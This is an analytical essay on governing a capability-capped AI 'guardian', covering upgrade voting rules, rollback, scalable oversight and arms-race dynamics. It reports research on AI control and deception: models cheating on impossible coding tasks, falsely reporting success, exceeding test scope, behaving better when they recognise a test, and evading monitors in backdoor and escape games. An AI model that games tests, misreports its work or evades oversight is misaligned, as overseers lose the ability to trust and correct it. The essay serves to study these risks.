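At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, got a phone call reporting that 250 Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. A second call raised the number to 2,200. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) says President Carter would have had between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had already taken off, though the president was not aboard. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow sent its data to the live display.

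Officers ended the alarm by checking a separate set of instruments. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, they checked the raw satellite data and the early-warning radars within minutes and found no sign of an attack. A similar false alarm occurred in June 1980, when a faulty 46-cent chip put the digit 2 into messages that normally reported 000 missiles. Command posts received warnings of two and then 200 submarine-launched missiles, which might have left as little as three minutes to respond. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed nothing unusual.

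On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites gave a false warning that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles (UPI, 2019). Such missiles take about half an hour to arrive, so Soviet leaders would have had less than that to respond. A mistake was also more dangerous at that time because the KGB's main objective since 1981 had been "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chief that the National Security Archive (2018) published. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, nevertheless reported the warning as a false alarm, because ground radar had not confirmed the launches and he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles.

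These episodes are strong evidence for having independent sensors already running when a warning comes, since nobody could have built a second radar network in seven minutes. They are weaker evidence for relying on people to stay calm. The National Security Archive summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the American alarms could have gone worse if relations had been tenser or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

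No attack was under way on any of these dates, so refusal could only have been right. The episodes therefore don't show how much harm refusal does when the warning is true, and they can't establish that refusing is the safest response to a machine's alarm.

A surprise attack was also very unlikely to begin with. Suppose the chance of one on a given night was one in a million, and the chance of a false alarm was one in a thousand. Even if the system never missed a real attack, only about 0.1 per cent of its alarms would be true. But if a rival's capability has doubled every year for several years, a report that it has doubled again is quite likely to be true.

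Waiting was also less risky in the nuclear cases than it would be with an upgrade. After an attack, the United States could still have retaliated with submarine-launched missiles, and launching early would not have saved any cities that Soviet missiles were about to hit. An upgrade helps only if it happens before the rival gets too far ahead, so authorizers who wait for certainty may lose the chance to act.

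### Powers that outlast the emergency

Approving a temporary upgrade is one way to act quickly without making a permanent commitment. Governments have long experience with temporary powers, most of it discouraging. *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (Binder, Cerna and colleagues, 2025) cites a database in which 166 of 180 constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency and judged 115 (13 per cent) unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies did.

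*Autocratization by Decree*, which covers sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016, finds that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Emergency powers may not have caused all of the increase, because the crisis behind a declaration can damage a democracy too. Similarly, whoever controls a guardian during an emergency could use its extra capability for purposes unrelated to the emergency.

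Declared emergencies also tend to last. In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four outdated emergencies were still in force, including a banking emergency from 1933, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. Congress ended them in 1976 and required presidents to renew any new emergency every year to keep it in force. This requirement has not limited emergencies very well. Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists its renewal in November 2025.

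In *Permanent Emergency*, Johnson blames prolonged emergencies on constitutions that specify how an emergency begins much more carefully than how it ends. After the terrorist attacks of 2015, France declared a 12-day state of emergency and kept it in force for two years. As it expired, parliament turned several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. A temporary upgrade could become permanent in the same way if the authorizers adopted the emergency capability cap as the normal one.

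As a remedy, the American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* that the executive could act alone after a terrorist attack for one week, or two at most if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60 per cent of the vote, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. A small minority could therefore end the emergency unless the need for it was obvious. A president who expected to need the opposition's votes would also use the powers more carefully from the start.

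Ackerman recognised that this gives the executive a reason to hide its mistakes, since bad news would lose it votes. The proposal therefore gives opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. For a guardian, the authorizers who voted against the temporary upgrade could lead the audit of how the operators used it.

The voting rule is harder to transfer. Suppose that in month five of the running example, ten authorizers approve a temporary increase from 100 to 150, which lapses unless they renew it every two months. Each authorizer misjudges the request 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others and of earlier votes.

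| Month | Votes needed out of ten | Chance of refusing a needed upgrade | Guardian's margin without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 3% | 1.50 |
| 7 | 6 | 3% | 1.33 |
| 9 | 7 | 12% | 1.19 |
| 11 | 8 | 32% | 1.06 |

The rule works as intended on unnecessary upgrades, cutting the chance of renewing one from 0.6 per cent when six votes are enough to less than 0.01 per cent when eight are needed. But an upgrade that was needed throughout would survive all four rounds of voting only 56 per cent of the time. Renewal also gets harder as losing a vote becomes more dangerous, because the guardian's rival keeps growing, unlike the attacks Ackerman was writing about, which shock a country and then recede.

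Rising majorities therefore suit a temporary upgrade against a threat that will soon pass. If the threat grows steadily, they make sense only as a deadline for completing the full review. In the example, that review takes three months, so the authorizers could finish it by month eight and replace the temporary upgrade with an ordinary one under the ordinary voting rule. They would need seven or eight votes only if they missed that deadline.

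### When nobody decides in time

The authorizers may still be arguing when time runs out, so the rules need to specify a default outcome. Anyone who prefers that outcome then has a reason to prolong the argument.

If the default is no upgrade, delay favours the rival and its supporters. A government with a secret project could stall without a veto by asking for more evidence, challenging the translation or failing to send a delegate, and after seven months its project would have caught up. It could also attack the authorizers to keep the committee from meeting and raising the cap. The guardian, in turn, has a reason to sound the alarm early and loudly, because silence from the committee counts as a refusal.

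These incentives reverse if the upgrade happens automatically when the deadline passes. The guardian and its operators would benefit from submitting the request late, with more evidence than the authorizers could read in time and a frightening estimate of the rival's speed. Authorizers who privately wanted the upgrade could let the deadline pass and avoid responsibility for it. Those who opposed it could no longer block it by preventing a vote and would have to win one.

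The Soviet Union built something like an automatic default for nuclear war, a system called Perimeter, because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond. According to the National Security Archive, if Perimeter lost contact with the leadership and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could launch the rockets that sent out the firing orders. This made an attack on the leadership less useful, but the nuclear expert Bruce Blair was uneasy about so much automation with so few people in control. For a guardian, the argument for an automatic upgrade is strongest in the same narrow case, when someone has killed or cut off the authorizers and independent sensors confirm it, but ordinary disagreement should not trigger one.

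When the authorizers can't agree on an upgrade, a small, reversible one is a compromise. A 10 per cent increase offsets about seven weeks of the rival's growth if the rival's capability doubles every year, but only 12 days if it doubles every three months. If each deadlock produced another 10 per cent increase, five deadlocks would raise the guardian's capability by 61 per cent. That is more than the 50 per cent increase the authorizers couldn't agree on, so the guardian would prefer a series of deadlocks to a decision.

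The best version of this default probably matches the rival's growth, which in the example means an increase of about 6 per cent for each month of delay. The margin stays the same, so the rival gains nothing by stalling. An independent agency should supply the figure for the rival's growth, because otherwise the guardian could enlarge its own default by reporting a faster rival. The increases should also stop after perhaps three months, which would take the guardian from 100 to 119. Without that limit, a year of deadlock would double its capability without any vote in favour. All of this assumes that rollback works, which nobody has shown for a system like this.

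A temporary upgrade also needs a default that determines whether it ends or continues if no one makes a new decision. Ackerman contrasts the German and Polish constitutions on this point. In Germany, a state of defence, the emergency for armed attack, continues until parliament votes to end it, which favours whoever holds the extra power. In Poland, an emergency ends after 90 days, or 150 with the one permitted extension, regardless of circumstances. Ackerman calls the Polish rule an invitation to lawlessness, because a government that still faces a real threat may ignore the limit.

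Bjørnskov and colleagues' study of unlawful emergencies offers some indirect support. They found that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that governments sometimes go around a strict rule. The operators of a guardian whose upgrade expired with a rival at 94 would face a similar temptation. The chip licences described earlier would make expiry harder to ignore, but the authorizers would be wiser to schedule the last vote for a month when the guardian could still manage without the upgrade.

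## How could anyone check that an upgraded guardian is still safe?

Voting rules and deadlines help only if somebody can tell a safe upgrade from an unsafe one. In the running example, the authorizers have spent months examining a guardian with a capability of 100 and must now judge one with a capability of 150. Some of what they learned about the first will be true of the second, but they don't know which parts. The evidence on this problem consists of theoretical arguments, games between language models, and outside reviews of one company's safety claims.

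### Why one approval doesn't cover the next version

Training that makes a system more capable can also make it less safe. Gong and colleagues give the example of a model that becomes more capable with further training but less reliable at refusing requests or protecting private data. A test of its skills would show only the improvement. They regard it as an open question whether protections that hold in one version survive a long series of different updates, such as a guardian would go through.

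New abilities can also expose a flaw in goals that haven't changed. Goertzel's Nanny should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. If the Nanny can only predict public opinion, it follows this rule by not taking those actions. But if an upgrade makes it very good at persuasion, it could follow the rule by first persuading the majority not to object. No test before the upgrade would have revealed this problem, because the Nanny couldn't yet change the majority's mind.

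An upgraded guardian would also take on harder work, and current models tend to behave worse as tasks get harder. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite company tests on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples.

Old tests also become less useful once models score close to the maximum, because a stronger model then gets much the same mark as a weaker one. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this had happened to the company's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research. A capable system may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its safety argument, along with the possibility that abilities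 and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the company's Mythos 5 model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Authorizers who saw a guardian behave better in tests after an upgrade would have the same doubt about the cause.

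An approval can still carry over within stated limits. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and for future models within a specified scope. Authorizers could likewise list the conditions under which an old finding stays valid, such as the same training method and tools. A 50 per cent increase in capability would probably violate at least one of these conditions.

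### Is a safe Nanny easier than a safe superintelligence?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a more basic objection in a chapter for the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*. They suggested that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. Both machines need goals that capture what people want, and both have to keep to those goals in situations nobody foresaw. If they are right, capping the guardian's capabilities saves its builders little work.

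Goertzel had already rejected as wholly implausible a stronger claim, that a Nanny would be *harder* to build than a friendly AI that improves itself. He argued that keeping goals fixed while a system radically rewrites itself raises hard philosophical and technical problems, and that solving them would only uncover engineering problems nobody can yet foresee. He also thought that creating something massively more intelligent than oneself involves huge, almost surely irreducible uncertainty. A Nanny, he thought, would be a very large and difficult project in ordinary science and engineering. His argument shows at most that the Nanny is the easier of two hard tasks, which Muehlhauser and Salamon could accept.

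Upgrades weaken Goertzel's reply, which depends on the Nanny staying roughly as its builders made it. In the running example, keeping a margin of 1.5 for ten years would raise the guardian's capability from 100 to 76,800. That much change is close to radical self-modification, even if people approved every step.

Part of Goertzel's advantage remains, because people can stop and inspect the guardian between upgrades. They only have to check that its goals survived the latest change, not prove in advance that those goals would survive every possible change. That is a much easier problem for the first few upgrades. Later, the authorizers would be approving something far more intelligent than themselves, which would bring back the uncertainty that Goertzel wanted to avoid.

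How to check an upgrade also depends on the guardian's design. Goertzel expected the guardian to have explicit goals, as in his OpenCog project, and conceded that the job might be harder if its designers understood the system poorly. Engineers could copy explicit goals into each new version and compare them with the old version's goals. Today's leading models acquire their aims through training, so the authorizers would have to infer those aims mostly from behaviour.

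### A chain of checkers

If people can't judge the new guardian unaided, the old one might help them. In *Chaining God* (2007), Stuart Armstrong imagined a series of AIs between humans and a vastly superior machine, each somewhat more capable than the last. Each AI would check that the next one up was trustworthy, and people would deal directly with the lowest.

Some current plans for aligning advanced AI have the same structure. Bowkis and colleagues describe one in which copies of a model, Agent N, work with human researchers to estimate the chance that its successor, Agent N+1, is pursuing a hidden objective. If the chance is low enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The plan requires a trustworthy first agent, and the hope is that a small gap between successive agents will keep each assessment within the older agent's abilities. Before approving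 each new agent, the developers also have to determine whether people will be able to assess its research well enough to judge the next version.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a red line, proposed by international scientists, under which no AI could improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper notes that nobody has made clear what counts as meaningful approval. Drawing on a two-day workshop with 20 experts, it proposes that developers should at least thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems and why they believe them safe. They should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. By this standard, people who sign a file that only the old guardian understands haven't meaningfully approved the upgrade.

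The timetable is also difficult. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. The guardian in the example would need three upgrades in that time.

### When the checker is weaker

Methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system are called scalable oversight. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well these methods work by having language models play against each other. One side tried to keep control and the other tried to defeat it.

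They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead gives ten-to-one odds of winning. Each model had separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight. They took its general ability rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, which they consider an imperfect measure. They used the results to predict how often a chain of overseers with the best number of steps would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

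| Game | Overseer's task | Side that gained more from general ability | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find a secret killer through discussion and votes | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
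| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional company's AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is by far the highest, but it is hardly better than chance, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. In the other games, the overseers would lose about nine times in ten. Success rates fall further as the gap grows.

The details are a little more encouraging. In three of the four games, extra ability helped the overseer more than its opponent. The exception was Backdoor Code, where more capable attackers were more likely to write a working backdoor but no better at hiding it.

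These are weak grounds for predicting what a guardian would do. The models were instructed to deceive, many backdoors would have been obvious to a human, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains. A 50 per cent increase in the guardian's capability also can't be converted into Elo points.

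### How many steps to use

The model is more useful for deciding how finely to divide a large increase. The overseer wins a step with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where *d* is its opponent's rating lead in the game. The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins every step, so its probability of success is the product of these probabilities. The table shows the results for an 800-point gap in general ability, assuming that each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. The columns differ in the overseer's rating lead in the game when both sides have equal general ability.

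| Steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25.0% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33.3% | 88.3% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 23.0% | 85.4% |
| 20 | Under 0.01% | 9.3% | 77.9% |

If the game gives the overseer no advantage, a single step is best, because dividing the gap into more steps only adds chances to lose. With an advantage of 400 points, four steps are nearly four times as likely to succeed as one, but twenty are hardly better than one. Engels and colleagues likewise found that more steps help as the gap grows if the game favours the overseer, while a single step is best if it favours the opponent.

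Authorizers should therefore look first for tests that favour the checker, since adding steps can't make up for a bad test. They could also split the checking for one upgrade into several steps. On the way from 100 to 150, engineers could build versions at 115 and 130 that never go on duty and only help to examine the next version.

Newer work tries to make each step more reliable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines statistical calibration with methods for making an agent act cautiously, and gives formal guarantees for agents that take a series of actions. Such calibration usually assumes that new cases resemble old ones, but an upgrade may make that untrue. The paper also cites work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on when debate stays reliable even if a debater hides a flaw in an argument too complicated to check.

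### Mistakes that nobody is trying to hide

Engels and colleagues' games include an opponent that tries to win. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a chain of upgrades can fail even without such an opponent. If Agent N and the human researchers can't find a way to make Agent N+1 safe, the researchers at least know they have failed. The more dangerous outcome is a convincing safety assessment with a mistake that neither people nor AI noticed.

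People make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 changed their minds. Scientists can correct such errors because they can find out they were wrong and try again. But a wrong judgement about a guardian might put an unsafe machine in charge before anyone discovers the error.

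Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to make errors harder to find. An AI might make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Training also rewards work that reviewers approve, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers miss. The guardian's builders could unintentionally create a similar problem over several upgrades if they learned which faults the authorizers notice and fixed only those.

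Builders may also be tempted to use a reliable check for training. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that if a weaker system can accurately judge a stronger one, its feedback could improve the stronger system. But a guardian trained to pass a particular check may pass it even if it is unsafe. The authorizers should keep some tests that the builders never use in training.

Combining the evidence is another source of error, because ten reassuring studies may share an assumption. Suppose the authorizers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new guardian is unsafe. They give it ten tests, each of which a safe guardian always passes and an unsafe one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, passing all ten reduces the chance that it is unsafe to about 0.02 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten tests rest on a false assumption and any guardian would pass them,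 the chance that it is unsafe is 2.5 per cent, about a hundred times higher. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods, including debate, don't yet combine such evidence satisfactorily.

Their paper argues its case with few measurements, and they accept that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch. But they suggest a practical exercise in which one team uses AI to hide errors in a collection of safety research and another tries to find them with AI assistance. Authorizers who regularly missed the planted errors would know not to trust their own approvals.

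### How risk adds up over many upgrades

Even a good check leaves some chance of failure, and a guardian would be upgraded many times. If each upgrade has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in 20 upgrades is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent. At one upgrade every seven months, 20 upgrades would take less than twelve years. Over the 200 years that Goertzel planned for, the guardian would need about 342 upgrades, and the chance of at least one serious failure would be 97 per cent.

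Engels and colleagues express the same decline as a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to 50 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent per upgrade, the half-life is 69 upgrades, or about 40 years in the example. At 5 per cent it is about eight years. If the rival's capability doubles every three months instead of every twelve, upgrades come four times as often, and the half-lives fall to about ten years and two years.

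One possible remedy is to take fewer, larger steps. Ten upgrades that each multiply the guardian's capability by 2.25 achieve as much as twenty that each multiply it by 1.5. This lowers the total risk only if the risk per step less than doubles. If the risk per step rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent, the total falls from 18 to 14 per cent, but if the risk per step rises to 4 per cent, the total rises to 34 per cent.

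Some risks, such as a mistake during the handover, are about the same for an upgrade of any size. But a larger upgrade also makes the new version less familiar, and the risk from unfamiliarity could grow faster than the size of the upgrade. To illustrate, suppose a 50 per cent upgrade has a 0.8 per cent risk from the handover and a 0.2 per cent risk from unfamiliarity, and combining two upgrades into one quadruples the risk from unfamiliarity. Reaching the same capability then has a total risk of 18.2 per cent with twenty upgrades, 14.9 per cent with ten and 18.5 per cent with five. Larger upgrades also give the guardian extra capability before it needs it.

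All these totals treat failures as independent. If every check shares one blind spot, failures tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one could be lower than 18 per cent. But a long run of successful upgrades would then be much less reassuring, because the same unnoticed mistake could affect all of them. A failure can also make later ones more likely, since a flawed guardian would help check its successor.

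### Confidence that rests on weakness

The best current example of an outside safety check is METR's review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

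This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It drew on extensive private data and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed their early warning threshold. A guardian's cap is also a threshold, and its inspectors might be just as unsure whether the guardian had crossed it.

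Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on the system being too weak to cause a catastrophe, and an upgrade removes that assurance. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of hidden bad aims, a 1 per cent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it has them, and a 50 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards. The overall risk is 0.05 per cent. If an upgrade raises the chance of being able to cause a catastrophe to 90 per cent and changes nothing else, the overall risk rises to 4.5 per cent, which is 90 times as high, even though the system's aims are no worse.

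A working guardian would already have lost much of this protection, because it has to be strong enough to defeat every rival. Its authorizers should therefore ask for a safety case that would hold even if the guardian could cause a catastrophe. That case would have to rely on alignment evidence and safeguards, which were the weaker parts of Anthropic's case. An upgrade that added only a narrow tool, such as a better detector for hidden computer centres, would be easier to defend, because the guardian's inability to do other things would still be some evidence of its safety.

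### Going back

If a fault appears only after activation, the authorizers may want to restore the old version. They would need a complete copy of it, including its memory, tools and settings, and computers that can run it without the new version's cooperation. Chip licences would help because they expire unless the authorizers renew them. The old version would also need new information about its rivals, since what it had would be months out of date.

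Restoring the old guardian doesn't undo what the new one has produced. Gong and colleagues warn that removing the source of a fault may not remove its effects on other systems. They cite experiments in which one model passed a trait to another through training data that didn't visibly contain it. If the new guardian had written software or training data for other systems, engineers would have to find and check all of it. Gong and colleagues describe a partial remedy called MemTX, which records where an AI's memories came from and what depends on them. A rollback also wouldn't remove any copies the new guardian had secretly made of itself elsewhere.

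The rival's progress is an even bigger obstacle. In the example, the authorizers activate the upgrade in month five, just as the old cap stops giving the required margin. Even on the first day, a rollback would leave the guardian too weak to be sure of winning. Seven months later, the rival would match the old version, regardless of the upgrade's size. If a fault appeared after that, the authorizers would have to choose between a guardian they don't trust and one that can't do its job.

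They could gain time by activating the upgrade early. If it took effect in month two, they could return to the old cap at any point in the next three months and still have the required margin. Like any earlier trigger, this would lead to more unnecessary upgrades.

People would also come to depend on the stronger guardian. Governments might close their own inspection agencies once it did the work better. Under Neyman's scheme, some of the AI systems that countries had been allowed to build would be too strong for the night watchman after a rollback, so every country would have to give them up at the same time. Governments and companies that relied on those systems would have a strong reason to oppose the rollback, even if they agreed that the new watchman was faulty.

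A second guardian at the same cap might be a more usable fallback. A separate team could build it with different data and methods and keep it switched off, so the authorizers could replace a faulty guardian without losing any margin. If each guardian had an independent 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 per cent. The real figure would probably be higher, because systems with similar training tend to share mistakes. The reserve would also be expensive, and thieves would have a second system to target.

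## Would repeated upgrades restart the arms race?

In every example so far, the rival's capability has doubled on schedule whatever the guardian did, but real rivals would react. Suppose a foreign project reaches 67, the margin falls to 1.5, and the authorizers raise the guardian from 100 to 150. They think of this as maintenance, but the government behind the project sees a machine with orders to stop its research become 50% more capable. It might give the project more chips, hide it better, or steal whatever it can't develop. When the project reaches 100, the authorizers have sound evidence that they need another upgrade, and no easy way to find out how much of the rival's progress was a response to the last one.

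### When defence looks like a threat

Political scientists call this pattern the security dilemma, and Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* gives the standard account. A state that arms to protect itself usually makes its neighbours less safe. They arm in turn, and everyone can end up with more weapons and no more security, even if nobody wanted to attack. Jervis thought the severity depended on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Border fortresses, for example, alarm hardly anyone because they are clearly defensive. The danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and the same weapons serve for both.

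A guardian comes close to that worst case. Its job is to get into other people's projects and stop them, so it needs an advantage in attack. The abilities that let it close a laboratory would also let it disable a government. Some upgrades are less alarming, such as a better detector for hidden computer centres, which can't shut down a power grid. A general increase in intelligence is more alarming because it improves all of the guardian's abilities at once, including its ability to attack.

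Refusing upgrades isn't safe either. In a book published two years earlier, Jervis had contrasted the spiral model, in which firmness frightens a defensive state into arming, with the deterrence model, in which weakness tempts an aggressive one. A government already racing for dominance would treat a refused upgrade as an opportunity. The authorizers have to guess which kind of rival they face, because a frightened government and an ambitious one would order much the same chips.

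### A simple test

Suppose the guardian must be *m* times as capable as its rivals, and that after each upgrade the rivals reach a fraction *c* of its new level. If that level is *G*, the rivals reach *c* × *G*, and the authorizers must raise the guardian to *m* × *c* × *G* to restore the margin. If *m* × *c* is greater than 1, each upgrade therefore makes another necessary, and each round multiplies the guardian's capability by *m* × *c*. If the product is 1 or less, the guardian needs no further upgrade.

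If the guardian must keep a margin of 1.5 over its rivals, upgrades continue only when *c*, the fraction of the guardian's capability that rivals reach, is above two-thirds. If *c* is 0.6, a guardian at 100 faces rivals at 60, so its margin is 1.67 and it needs no further upgrade. If *c* is 0.8, the rivals reach 80 and the guardian has to go to 120, then 144, and about 619 after ten rounds.

| Fraction rivals reach (*c*) | Growth in ten rounds, margin 1.2 | Margin 1.5 | Margin 2 |
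|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | None | 6.2 times |
| 0.7 | None | 1.6 times | 29 times |
| 0.8 | None | 6.2 times | 110 times |
| 0.9 | 2.2 times | 20 times | 357 times |
| 1.0 | 6.2 times | 58 times | 1,024 times |

A larger required margin makes the guardian safer in any one contest, but it also makes a race easier to start. If cautious authorizers insist on a margin of 2, they need to hold every rival below half the guardian's level. If they can't, they will keep approving upgrades indefinitely.

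The test doesn't show whether upgrades cause the rivals' growth, because the guardian grows just as fast if the rivals would have reached 80 anyway. An upgrade fuels the race only if it raises *c*, so the authorizers would want to know whether rivals' chip purchases rise above their earlier trend after each announcement.

Enforcement lowers *c* if it is quick. If the guardian finds a project at half its own level and the project's capability doubles every year, inspectors have about five months to close the project before it passes two-thirds of the guardian's level. If the capability doubles every three months, they have about five weeks.

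A rival's secrecy may leave *c* unchanged but raise the value the authorizers assume. If *c* is 0.6 and they assume 0.8 to be safe, they will multiply the guardian's capability by six in ten rounds, even though their rivals never made an upgrade necessary. The authorizers should probably keep secret how each upgrade works, so that rivals can't copy it, but publish its size, because rivals who don't know the size will plan for the worst.

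Leaks push *c* towards 1, because a rival that steals the new version has matched it. Such a theft may not be very hard. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. If rivals normally stop at 0.6 but theft lets them draw level in two rounds out of ten, the guardian needs two upgrades of 50 per cent and ends up at 2.25 times its original level. Ideas are also easier to steal than computer centres, which is an argument for upgrades that add computing power over upgrades that depend on a new technique.

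### Two ways to be trapped

The test assumes that rivals respond. Conitzer uses two small games to ask whether they would choose to. The games are about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. They came out of an October 2026 event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where some people described the problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma and others disagreed.

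In both games, two parties each decide whether to start. Starting is worth 1 to the party that does it and nothing to the other. It also brings expected damage *r*, which both parties suffer equally. If both start, the expected damage adds up to 2*r* in one game. In the other it stays at *r*, for instance because such processes either always end in disaster or never do.

| What the parties do | Damage adds up | With *r* = 3/4 | Damage doesn't add up | With *r* = 3/2 |
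|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2*r* each | −1/2 each | 1 − *r* each | −1/2 each |
| One starts: payoff to the starter | 1 − *r* | 1/4 | 1 − *r* | −1/2 |
| One starts: payoff to the other | −*r* | −3/4 | −*r* | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the damage adds up and *r* is 3/4, the result is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each party does better by 1/4 if it starts, whatever the other does, so both start and each gets −1/2, though both would have preferred the 0 they get if neither starts. The dilemma arises only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. When *r* is 1/4, both parties start and both end up better off than if neither had. When *r* is 3/2, starting hurts the starter more than it helps, so neither party has a reason to start.

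In a Prisoner's Dilemma, authorizers can't rely on a rival's promise alone to hold back, because the rival gains 1/4 by breaking it even if the authorizers keep theirs. The penalty for breaking the promise has to exceed that gain, and if inspectors catch only half of all violations, it has to exceed 1/2. A guardian could impose that penalty on a rival. It is much less clear who could impose it on the guardian's authorizers, and a rival that can't penalize them will expect them to go ahead with the upgrade.

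When the damage doesn't add up and *r* is 3/2, the game is a Stag Hunt. Neither party wants to start alone, but if one is going to start anyway, the other may as well join in, since the danger is already there and it can at least have the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable, where each would light candles only if the other did. They might have got into the habit of lighting candles when only tiny ones were on sale, and kept it when the shops switched to huge ones. A long run of small, harmless upgrades could create a similar habit in the authorizers and their rivals.

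In a Stag Hunt, the authorizers need to be confident enough that the rival will hold back before they do the same. Starting gives −1/2 for certain. Holding back gives 0 if the rival also holds back and −3/2 if it doesn't, so it is the better choice only if the chance of the rival holding back is above two-thirds. Inspections that raised the authorizers' confidence from 60 to 70 per cent would change their decision, and so would an exaggerated threat report that lowered it from 70 to 60.

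Conitzer thinks the real situation lies somewhere between the two games. If the second process adds a fraction *a* of the first one's damage, the case with *r* = 3/2 is a Stag Hunt when *a* is below two-thirds, and the case with *r* = 3/4 is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *a* is above one-third. Nobody can currently measure *a* or *r*, and Conitzer doubts that people even know how to think about where the process would lead.

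The games also leave out the fear of ending up at somebody else's mercy, which is the main reason for having a guardian. When the damage adds up and *r* is 3/2, nobody should ever start. But if a party that fails to match a starter also loses 3/4 through being dominated, its payoff falls to −9/4, compared with −2 for matching, and the game becomes another Stag Hunt.

### The escalator clauses

The London naval treaties of the 1930s are probably the closest precedent for a cap with a built-in procedure for raising it. The 1930 treaty limited the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines until the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept these limits, so the three navies wanted protection against shipbuilding by countries outside the limits.

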